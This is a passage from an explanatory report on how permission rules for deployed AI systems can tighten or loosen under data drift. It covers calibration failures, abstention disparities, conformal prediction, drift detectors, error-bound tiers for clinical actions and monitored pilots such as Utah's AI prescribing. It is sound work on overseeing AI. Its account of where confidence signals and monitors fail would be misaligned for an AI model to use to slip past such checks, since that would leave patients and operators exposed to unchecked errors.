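Fang and colleagues propose tracking the level of agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, though their study only assessed individual cases. A fall in agreement would be ambiguous, since a new scanner might make the hospital's five models less accurate without affecting the product. The approach also needs a lot of labelled data at the start. The full training set had 18,370 studies, and the benefit levelled off only after about 10,000, which is more than many small hospitals could label.

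Stanford HAI suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after deployment. Vendors are well placed to do this because they can inspect their own models and may serve hundreds of hospitals. If 50 hospitals install the same new scanner and each takes 20 images a day, a vendor can pool 4,000 images in four days, while a single hospital would need 200 days to collect that many. But a vendor has a commercial reason to set a high threshold for alarms, so hospitals would need to know the threshold and keep some checks of their own.

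## Why a system's own confidence misleads when data change

When data change, an AI system's confidence comes from the same model whose reliability is in doubt. Confidence is still an obvious signal for a permission rule to use, because most models can give it with every output, whereas a drift monitor needs many cases before it raises an alarm. In the Turing Institute's example, a medical system stops issuing diagnoses when its confidence falls below 85%.

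### Calibration on old and new data

To measure calibration, an engineer groups a system's outputs by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were correct. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases before a change in the data and another 1,000 afterwards, and states the same confidences both times:

| Stated confidence | Cases (of 1,000) | Correct on old data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
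| 95% | 600 | 95% | 88% |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | 62% |
| 60% | 100 | 60% | 50% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated and observed accuracy, weighted by the number of cases. It is zero on the old data. On the new data it is

0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 18 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.6 percentage points

When engineers set a rule that lets the system act alone at 95% confidence, the error rate among the permitted actions was 5%. It is now 12%. The rule still permits as many actions as before because it checks only the system's confidence, which has not changed.

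Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in image classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They used temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. Then they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the test images at five strengths each. On one set of small photographs, temperature scaling cut the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 12.7 points to 4.9, but the ECE was still 18 points or more for the worst quarter of the distortions. On advertising data with randomly replaced categories, the corrected probabilities were slightly worse than the uncorrected ones.

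Averaging the outputs of several networks, each trained from a different random start, worked better. The median ECE on the small photographs was 3.7 points, though it was 11 points or more for a quarter of the distortions. Five networks gave most of the benefit and needed about five times the computation of one. Every method still got worse as the distortions grew stronger.

### Current language models

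Those networks are small and old by today's standards, but larger models have a similar weakness. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was close enough. The researchers compared these estimates with official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' estimate was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, the models tended to be underconfident.

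When drift makes a task harder, confidence probably falls less than accuracy. Models built to reason at length did much better on the life-table test, stating 53.5% on average against a true 54.2%, while ordinary chat models stated 66.5% against 52.8%.

Good calibration on one task does not carry over to another, as two studies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, found that its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy of 92.8%. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked the Ultra version to estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry, and then to try:

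| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it solved nine. It had selected the conjectures itself, keeping those it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. This selection probably exaggerates the gap because it favors conjectures whose chances the model overestimated. The estimates still had some value for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%).

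A model's confidence can even fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Five models scored worse on a combined measure of accuracy and calibration than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. Newer models are not always better, since one of the most recent Google models in the test came last.

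Developers can train or adjust a model to produce better probabilities, but the improvement only partly carries over when the data change. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that a model trained on mathematics problems also became better calibrated on two sets of general questions, though errors remained. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of a calibration method worked well on the data used to set it up but did worse than the model's raw probabilities on a different set of mathematics problems.

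A rule could instead rely on a language model to decline when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models do this. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer fully correctly that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly, more than any other model, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer about 370 wrongly and decline to answer at most 60. In the October version of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. A rule that works with one model may therefore fail when a company switches to another, even a more knowledgeable one.

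### Withholding uncertain decisions

Permission rules that use confidence usually let the system act when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise have it abstain and pass the case to a person. Abstention normally raises the average accuracy of the decisions the system still makes, but accuracy can fall for one group of people even as the average rises.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, give the example of a model that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then confidently clears patients who have fluid and no tube, many of whom nobody has treated yet. Suppose there are 100 such patients:

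- The model is right about 50, with high confidence in 20 cases.
- It is wrong about the other 50, with high confidence in 35 cases.

Without abstention, the system's accuracy for this group is 50%. With a threshold, it decides only the 55 high-confidence cases and gets 20 right, or 36%, because abstention removes only the errors made with low confidence. If drift brings in more of these patients, errors rise among the decisions the rule permits, while the system's average confidence may hardly change.

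In experiments on five datasets, average accuracy improved on all of them as the models abstained more. But on a set of portraits where the task was to identify hair colour, accuracy for the worst-off group fell. In a language task, the worst-off group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model withheld half its answers, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Training a model to be about equally accurate for every group before adding the abstention threshold largely solved the problem, but developers need to know which group each training example belongs to.

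Later work has found the same problem in other settings. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), a model that predicted incomes and withheld uncertain predictions had a false-negative rate that differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. Groups can also differ in how often they get a decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes unequal results to the concentration of uncertainty in groups that are rare in the training data. The effect is not universal. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predicted whether pupils would answer a question correctly withheld about 20% of predictions. The share was 19–22% for every gender, though it ranged from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones.

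A company should therefore record both errors and abstentions for each group. Broad categories may not be enough, since *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that checks on them can miss differences between smaller subgroups. An institution could also abuse abstention by citing uncertainty as a reason to turn away people it would prefer not to serve, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out.

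### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer and a confidence with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works with any model, however badly calibrated. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the standard version, which is easy to follow for a warehouse robot that estimates the distance to the next obstacle:

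1. Engineers set aside 99 past estimates that they did not use for training, and measure the true distances.
2. They calculate the size of each error and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a set that should be right 90% of the time, they take the 90th error in the list, say 0.4 metres.
4. When the robot next estimates 5 metres, the set is every distance from 4.6 to 5.4 metres.

The robot can then choose a speed that lets it stop within 4.6 metres. The 90% figure holds because the new error, when ranked with the old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and in 90 of them it is no larger than 0.4 metres.

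That argument assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drift breaks this assumption. If dust on the camera makes errors larger, so that 75% of them are below 0.4 metres, the set looks the same as before but is right only 75% of the time.

Even without drift, the 90% is an average over all cases. If a tenth of the aisles are dark, the set could be right 94% of the time in bright aisles and 54% in dark ones and still average 90% (0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54%).

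A robot can also use this method to choose actions and decide when to ask for help. Suppose someone tells the robot to fetch the blue pallet, and there are two. Its language model gives the left pallet a probability of 0.48, the right one 0.44, and waiting 0.08. If the cut-off calculated from past cases is 0.3, the set contains both pallets, so the robot asks which one the person meant. If only one action passes the cut-off, the robot takes that action without asking.

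Here the guarantee covers the robot and its helper together. Suppose that out of 1,000 orders, 400 produce a set of several actions that always includes the right one, and 600 produce a single action. A 90% guarantee allows 100 failures, and all of them could be among the 600 single actions. The robot would then be right only 83% of the time when it acts alone. Drift that makes the model confidently wrong is especially harmful because the robot asks for help less often while making more mistakes.

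### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès dropped the assumption of exchangeability by letting the set grow after each miss and shrink after each success. Let α be the target share of misses, here 0.1, and let err(t) be 1 if the set missed the true answer at step t and 0 if it did not. The working level α(t) then changes by

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

where γ sets how fast the method reacts. With γ = 0.05, the robot's first few steps might be:

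| Step | α(t) | Share of past errors the set allows for | Result | α(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Contains the true distance | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | Misses | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | Misses | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | Contains the true distance | 0.020 |

Each miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel out one miss. Since α(t) can never fall below −γ or rise above 1 + γ, misses and successes have to balance in the long run. The average miss rate over T steps differs from the target by at most

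(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ)

This holds however the data change. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, with a target of 90%. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed version failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version stayed close to the target. They highlighted four stocks because the fixed version had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12 they examined.

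The guarantee applies only to the average over many decisions, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the original guarantee. With γ = 0.005, the value used, the average miss rate after T decisions can differ from the 10% target by up to 181/T. After 1,000 decisions the miss rate could still be 28%, and it takes 18,100 decisions to bring the bound down to one percentage point. The next decision has no guarantee. Starting at α(1) = 0.1, the set could miss 23 times in a row before it grew to include every possible answer. A useless method could satisfy the same long-run guarantee by including every answer nine times out of ten and none the tenth time.

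The robot example also shows a problem for permission rules. If the set misses at step 5, α(6) is −0.025 and the set includes every possible distance, even zero, so the robot has to stop. The set cannot miss for the next five steps because it includes everything, yet each step counts as a success. α(t) climbs back to zero, and the set shrinks enough that the robot may start moving again, even though nobody has cleaned the camera and none of the five successes was evidence that its estimates had improved.

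The method also needs the true answer after each decision. A robot can measure a distance again as it gets closer, but if a hospital learns outcomes after 90 days, its adjustments would lag behind changes in the data by at least that long.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Some designers add a separate detector for inputs unlike those in the training data. A typical detector measures how far a new input is from the training examples and raises an alarm beyond a certain distance. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues propose using such detectors as runtime monitors that trigger a fallback, but acknowledge that it is not yet clear how widely the detectors work.

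Simple detectors can work well for known problems. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a Renault factory where an AI model checks photographs of welds. The model's accuracy drops sharply when images are too dark, too bright or blurred, so a monitor checks for those faults. An independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 images. It caught at least 90% of the seriously degraded images of each kind, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. On a production line with fewer bad images, the share of false alarms would probably be higher.

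Problems that nobody anticipated are much harder to detect, and the model's own uncertainty is a poor guide. *Trust Issues* (2020) concludes that uncertainty does not reliably reveal unfamiliar inputs in tables of medical data. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten kinds of bacteria, then tested them with DNA from 60 other kinds mixed in. Even the best method was right on less than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

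No detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. To be usable, a detector has to accept most familiar inputs, say 95% of them. If a new disease produces X-rays that all look like the ones it accepts, for instance because they resemble ordinary pneumonia, the detector will accept them too, because it can't reject them without also rejecting ordinary pneumonia cases. A designer therefore has to assume something about how unfamiliar inputs will differ, and the detector can fail when that assumption is wrong.

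### Which signals may loosen a rule

A poorly calibrated signal can still be useful for tightening a rule. If low confidence, a wide prediction set or an alarm about an unfamiliar input makes the system withhold an action unnecessarily, the result is a delay or some extra work for a person. This may be acceptable if it is infrequent and the fallback is safe. High confidence and the absence of an alarm are much weaker evidence, and neither should add actions to the permitted set, because both are common when a model is wrong about something new.

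To loosen a rule safely, a company needs recent correct answers from the conditions in which the system now works. Suppose a hospital will let a system act alone when its confidence is 95%, provided that fewer than 5% of those decisions are wrong. If staff check 59 recent decisions made at that confidence and find no errors, the hospital can be 95% sure that the error rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If they find one error, they need 93 checks to be equally sure. At ten checks a day, this takes between one and two weeks, and the results don't cover a scanner that arrived yesterday. The extra permission should therefore lapse when a drift monitor raises an alarm or the checks become too old. The checks also need to include the groups and conditions where confident errors are most likely, or the hospital may loosen the rule for patients it has barely tested.

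Confidence scores that are too high but rank cases correctly can also help staff choose which decisions to review. If staff have time to review a fifth of all decisions, they can start with the least confident ones. This makes better use of their time without giving the system any new permissions.

It is harder to decide where to use adaptive conformal inference, because it loosens automatically after a run of successes. That is reasonable for delivery estimates, where a 10% miss rate does little harm. For a robot working near people, engineers could let the method lower the robot's speed below a fixed cap but never raise it above the cap, and require a camera check before the robot moves again after a stop.

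## How falling data quality shrinks the permitted set

Input checks and drift monitors can show that a system's data have worsened, but someone still has to decide which actions to withdraw. A missing value that makes one action dangerous may hardly matter for another, so withdrawing every action would be wasteful. Whether to withdraw a particular action depends on how serious an error would be and how much evidence there is that errors are rare.

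### An error limit for each action

Suppose an action has value V if it is right and causes a loss L if it is wrong, while the fallback, such as leaving the decision to a person, is worth zero. If p is the probability of an error, the average value of the action is

(1 − p)V − pL

This is positive as long as p is less than V/(V + L). Nobody knows p exactly, so a cautious rule uses an upper bound U, the highest error rate that is still plausible given the evidence:

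permit the action only while U ≤ V / (V + L)

Versions of this rule date from the 1970s. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* discusses Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. In computing, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyzes Chow's rule, under which a classifier answers only if its chance of error is below the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error. If that ratio is 0.2, the classifier answers whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%. A permission rule likewise depends only on which side of the limit p is on, so an upper bound on p is enough.

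### A clinical example

Consider an AI system that manages medicines for people with long-term illnesses and can take three actions. The values and losses are invented:

| Action | V | L | Error limit | Minimum error-free test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind the patient to take a drug | 1 | 4 | 20% | 14 |
| Make a small change to the dose | 2 | 48 | 4% | 74 |
| Stop the drug | 5 | 495 | 1% | 299 |

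The last column uses the same calculation as the 59 error-free checks in the previous section. At 95% confidence, n independent cases without an error rule out any error rate p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below 5%, so the upper bound is about 3/n:

| Relevant test cases, no errors | Upper bound on p | Permitted set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Reminder, dose change, stopping the drug |
| 100 | 3% | Reminder, dose change |
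| 30 | 10% | Reminder |

Now suppose the hospital tested the system on 1,000 patients with complete records, 100 with no recent kidney test, and 30 with neither a recent kidney test nor an up-to-date list of their other drugs. The system made no errors in any group. It may stop a drug for a patient with a complete record, but if a recent kidney test is missing, it may only change the dose or send a reminder. If the drug list is also out of date, it may only send a reminder. The permitted set shrinks even without any observed errors because there is less evidence about how the system performs for these patients.

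Drug safety specialists use the same bound. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if a side effect never appears in a trial of n patients, the upper limit on its risk is 3/n, and the rule also works for subgroups. In a trial of 3,000 people, 60 of them over 85, the limit would be 0.1% overall but 5% for the oldest patients. The paper notes that this can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. Similarly, the medicines system may never make a mistake with such patients, even if its bound is 10%.

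One objection is that the rule should use the best estimate of p instead of the upper bound. A common estimate after n cases without an error is 1/(n + 2), which assumes that every error rate was equally likely beforehand. The estimate is just under 1% after 100 cases, which would allow the system to stop drugs, and about 3% after 30 cases, which would allow it to change doses. In each case, the more cautious upper bound forbids that action.

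*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives a reason to accept this. It argues that a system should be cautious while much is uncertain and become less so as it learns, instead of always planning for the worst or always going by the average. The upper bound becomes less cautious in this way, falling from about seven percentage points above the best estimate after 30 cases to 0.2 points above it after 1,000. Using it also means that whoever wants the permission must collect the evidence. But if the true error rate is 0.1%, patients whose drug the system could have stopped lose an average benefit of 4.5 each because of the extra caution.

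The values and losses are also open to dispute. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to set a treatment threshold, despite several attempts to measure one. A permission rule is slightly easier to set because it depends only on the ratio of L to V. The hospital can estimate how many correct actions would make up for one wrong one, which is 99 for stopping the drug. The rule requires roughly 3(1 + L/V) error-free cases, so doubling the estimated harm about doubles the testing.

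An action's limit depends on the ratio of its value to its loss, so the action with the most harmful errors is not always the first to leave the permitted set. For example, an emergency antidote with a value of 300 and a loss of 100 would have a limit of 75%. It would stay in the permitted set after the reminder had left it, even though an error with the antidote does 25 times as much harm as an error with the reminder.

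More evidence does not always restore a permission. Twenty errors in 1,000 cases give an upper bound on the error rate of about 2.9%, almost the same as no errors in 100. Both bounds are too high to let the system stop the drug. Further testing may be enough to restore the permission after 100 error-free cases, but after 20 errors in 1,000 it would mostly confirm that the system errs too often.

### Deciding which test cases are relevant

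In practice, the hard part is deciding which old cases are similar enough to the new one to count. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a method, called an uncertainty wrapper, that does this with a decision tree. The tree groups inputs by measures of their quality. The method then calculates an upper bound on each group's error from cases that were not used to build the tree.

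*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) applies the method to a network that recognizes traffic signs. Each group kept at least 200 cases, and the bounds used 99.9% confidence. At that level, 200 cases with no errors still give a bound of about 3.4%, which is low enough to permit the dose change but not stopping the drug. The high confidence level makes sense when there are many groups, because with 20 groups and 95% bounds, about one bound could be too low by chance.

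The choice of quality measures also matters, because a measurement that looks normal by itself may be doubtful if the rest of the sample is unusual. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) uses wrappers for blood samples, with measures based on the whole sample as well as the individual data point.

The cases in a narrower group are more relevant, but there are fewer of them, as in the small driving domains. If the hospital splits its 100 patients without a kidney test into four age groups of 25, the bound in each is about 12%, and the system can no longer change a dose for any of them. A tree also has sharp boundaries, so two nearly identical patients can get different permitted sets, and small changes in a measurement can switch a permission on and off.

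### Fixed tiers

The simplest way to apply the rule is to calculate a few permitted sets in advance and switch between them when predefined conditions are met. This keeps much of the predictability of a fixed rule.

Utah has tiers of this kind for AI systems that prescribe medicines. In a pilot that began in the winter of 2025–26, Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the system handles renewals in that class on its own, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. If the doctors found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2%, low enough to permit an action when an error does up to about 80 times as much harm as a correct action does good.

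TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, on the other 9%. If they disagreed with 23 of 250 renewals and each disagreement counted as an error, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 13%. At that rate, the system should renew a prescription only if an error is at most about seven times as bad as a correct renewal is good.

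But many of these disagreements may have been harmless. About three months into the pilot, an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page described the reported disagreements as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The same reviews could support very different permissions depending on what counts as an error, so a permission rule needs to define errors before the reviews begin.

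A second Utah pilot, which started in October 2026, covers eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they go out, and then spot-checks at least 10% each month. After 100 error-free cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%. That seems acceptable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be too high for decisions to stop an important drug.

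Counting cases is a weak basis for a tier because the count never goes down. Suppose doctors have approved 500 acne prescriptions and the company then replaces the model that assesses patients' faces. The count is still 500, though perhaps almost none of those cases are relevant to the new model. TechTarget cites Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, who warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. An adaptive tier would reset the count after such a change. People can also remove actions directly. Utah dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list after the state's medical licensing board protested, according to HealthDay.

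### Removing low-confidence actions

Tiers become impractical when a system has billions of possible actions. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early system that dealt with this at Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and predicted how different settings of the cooling equipment would affect energy use. It also calculated its confidence that each possible action was good, and discarded those it had low confidence in. The permitted set could therefore change every five minutes without anyone listing the actions in advance.

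The confidence check was one of eight safety mechanisms. The system checked each remaining action against limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local controller then checked it again against its own limits. If the AI broke a safety constraint or an operator switched it off, the cooling reverted to conventional rules. These rules were an unusually good fallback because data centres already ran on them.

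Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of conditions than it might have handled, and accepted smaller energy savings in return. Savings still rose from 12% when autonomous control began to around 30% nine months later, which shows that an AI system can be useful with a restricted set of actions. The company planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao do not report how many actions the confidence check removed or whether it prevented any problems, so it is unclear from the savings whether the check worked.

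Action removal can fail when a model's data change, because the model can be confident and wrong. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) found that, as a robot's inputs shifted over time, confidence still ranked its decisions well enough to choose which ones to hand over. It recommends adding a separate detector if the robot is likely to encounter kinds of things it wasn't trained on. Google's fixed limits served a similar purpose because they applied regardless of the model's confidence.

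### Blending the AI's recommendation with a reference

A system can also follow the AI partly. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, gives the AI's recommendation a weight α between 0 and 1, with the rest going to a reference process that the organization has validated separately:

executed action = α × (AI recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation)

If the AI proposes holding 60% of a fund in shares, the reference allocation is 40% and α is 0.25, the fund holds 45% in shares. As the evidence gets worse, α falls and the allocation moves back towards 40%.

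To choose α, Dixon's policy weighs the expected return against several penalties, including one for departing from the reference. Another penalty is α times a quantity called Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = H × (1 + D) × C

H measures how uncertain the organization is about the state of the world, from 0 to 1. D measures how far its beliefs have moved since the last step, and C is the loss it expects given those beliefs. Suppose a crisis would cause a loss of 10 units and a calm market would cause none. If the probability of a crisis is steady at 20%, H is 0.72, D is 0 and C is 2, so BaR is 1.4. If the probability jumps to 40%, H rises to 0.97, D to 0.10 and C to 4, and BaR roughly triples to 4.3. The AI's stated confidence is not part of this formula, and when Dixon changed only that confidence, α stayed the same.

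Under this formula, if the probability of a crisis settles at 99%, little uncertainty is left and BaR drops to 0.8, below its value when a crisis was unlikely. BaR therefore measures uncertainty more than danger, so the policy has to rely on its separate penalty for operational risk when a crisis is nearly certain.

Dixon compared six ways of choosing α in simulated markets. Besides the new policy, which plans ahead, there were a fixed α, a confidence threshold, a rule based only on past reliability, a simple "Bayesian shrinkage" towards the reference, and a rule modelled on SR 11-7, US guidance on managing the risks of banks' models. All six had the same information. These were the best two in each setting, averaged over 100 runs, with higher scores better:

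| Quality of the AI | Best policy | Score | Second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Simple shrinkage | −0.0016 | Dixon's policy | −0.0022 |
| Fragile | Dixon's policy | 0.0482 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0389 |
| Improving | Dixon's policy | 0.0557 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0077 |
| High | Dixon's policy | 0.0472 | SR 11-7 style | −0.0042 |

When the AI was always poor, simple shrinkage won by a tiny margin, because it moved to the reference at once and there was nothing to gain from waiting for the AI to improve. Dixon's policy won the other three cases, but those wins are less impressive because the score is Dixon's own measure of good governance. It penalizes giving weight to the AI when risk is high, much as the policy itself does. On the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, Dixon's policy only tied with the confidence threshold for the best average rank.

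Another set of simulations, with 500 runs per setting, shows the trade-off in annual growth:

| Quality of the AI | Reference only | AI only | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

With the fragile AI, blending turned a loss into a gain and cut the average worst fall in value from 34.8% to 12.5%. With the perfect AI, blending achieved only a third of the possible improvement over the reference. Much like the upper bound in the clinical example, blending protects against a bad system but slows the use of a good one.

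The results on historical market data were worse. When Dixon degraded the AI's outputs to imitate an unreliable system, blending raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.83 to 0.99. When the outputs were highly reliable, blending lowered the ratio from 1.56 to 0.39. In another test, better evidence raised α from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the blended Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon presents these tests as checks that α responds to evidence quality, not as proof of a good investment strategy. They support that claim, but an organization would also want evidence that giving the AI more weight leads to better decisions.

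Blending works only if every action between two acceptable ones is also acceptable. A dose halfway between two safe doses is usually safe. But if an AI steers left around an obstacle and the reference controller steers right, the average is straight ahead, into the obstacle. For choices like these, the system has to follow either the AI or the reference controller.

### When the limits are wrong or the bound is missing

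All the limits so far assume that the fallback does no harm. If handing the decision over does 5 units of harm, for example, the limit for stopping the drug rises from 1% to 2%. The tuberculous meningitis paper makes the same point about treatment: withholding it does more harm when the patient is severely ill.

A more basic problem is that sometimes nobody can put a useful upper bound on p. For example, a patient with a newly discovered disease may resemble none of the test cases. The bound is then 100%, and the rule permits only the fallback. That may be the right result, but it depends on someone noticing that the old cases are irrelevant. If the software counts 1,000 patients with ordinary pneumonia as evidence about the new disease, it will calculate a worthless bound of 0.3%.

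*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states this condition formally for a robot that acts alone only when its predicted uncertainty is below a threshold. The guarantee holds after each update to the robot's memory if the calibration trials are independent samples from the robot's current working conditions. The method also divides the allowed chance of a mistaken guarantee among the rounds of calibration, so with five rounds and a total of 5%, each round gets 1%. For stopping the drug, the hospital would then need a new set of 459 error-free cases in each of the five rounds, instead of 299 cases once.

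The cases must also be independent. If the 1,000 cases are ten visits by each of 100 patients, and the system tends to be either right on all of a patient's visits or wrong on all of them, the bound may be closer to 3% than to 0.3%.

Some actions are too rare for this kind of evidence. A small clinic where the system would stop a drug twice a month needs more than 12 years to collect 299 cases, and the first ones will be out of date by then. The clinic could pool its cases with other clinics or reduce the harm from each error. Suppose each order to stop a drug is delayed by a day, and a pharmacist catches nine in ten wrong orders before they do any harm. The average loss from an error falls from 495 to about 50, the limit rises to about 9%, and 32 error-free cases are enough. The clinic also needs to check that the pharmacist keeps catching errors at that rate.

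A system can meet any error limit by withholding every action, but then it isn't useful. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) therefore also requires the system to act in a minimum share of cases. If wrong automated decisions make up at most 5% of all cases and the system decides at least 80% of all cases, then at least 75% of all cases get a correct automated decision, and at most 6.25% of the automated decisions are wrong. A company that reports only its error rate could hide that its permitted set has shrunk to almost nothing.

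### When withheld actions stop producing data

Shrinking the permitted set can also eliminate the evidence needed to expand it again. Suppose a hospital's system stops 25 drugs a month without errors, and the hospital counts only the last 12 months. That gives 300 cases, one more than the minimum. Then a software fault blocks the action for a month. The count falls to 275, the upper bound on the system's error rate rises to 1.1%, and the system loses the permission. Because it now produces no new cases, the count drops by another 25 each month and reaches zero within a year, although the system never made a mistake. A rule for software agents that only removes actions during a task avoids this problem if each new task starts with a fresh set, but a rule for a permanent service does not.

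Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. Medicine has an older name for it, verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains in a study of AI that predicts heart problems from electrocardiograms. Doctors order a definitive test for only some patients, so the patients with known diagnoses are not typical of everyone the system will assess. The upper bound can therefore be wrong even with many cases.

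The effect can also distort a model that keeps learning. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers a gate that blocks actions it scores as low-value. If it wrongly gives an action a low score, nobody observes the outcome, so the score never improves. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that training only on accepted cases can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the right one. This worst-case result doesn't indicate how large the distortion usually is.

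One remedy is to let every kind of action go ahead at least occasionally, at random. The paper on gating proposes a minimum probability of execution for this, though how high it should be is still an open question. The experiment risks little with reminders but could cause very large losses when the action is stopping a drug. After 100 error-free cases, the error rate could still be 3%, and at that rate each stopped drug would lose 10 units on average (0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 495 = −10). Collecting the missing 199 cases could therefore lose almost 2,000 units, about as much as four wrongly stopped drugs.

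Checking a random sample of decisions is safer than executing a random sample of actions. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a working system for sorting online content by quality, uses random checks to estimate how many bad items get through. People usually label the items the system escalates, but only a random sample of those it passes automatically. Each sampled item then counts as 1/q items, where q is the probability that it was selected.

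Suppose the system passes 10,000 items, and reviewers check 5% of them and find three bad ones. Each represents 20, so about 60 bad items got through. If reviewers also found 200 bad items among those escalated, the system missed about 60 of 260, or 23%. Without this weighting, the miss rate would appear to be 3 in 203, about 1.5%. An estimate based on three items is still rough, since finding one more would add 20 to the estimated number missed.

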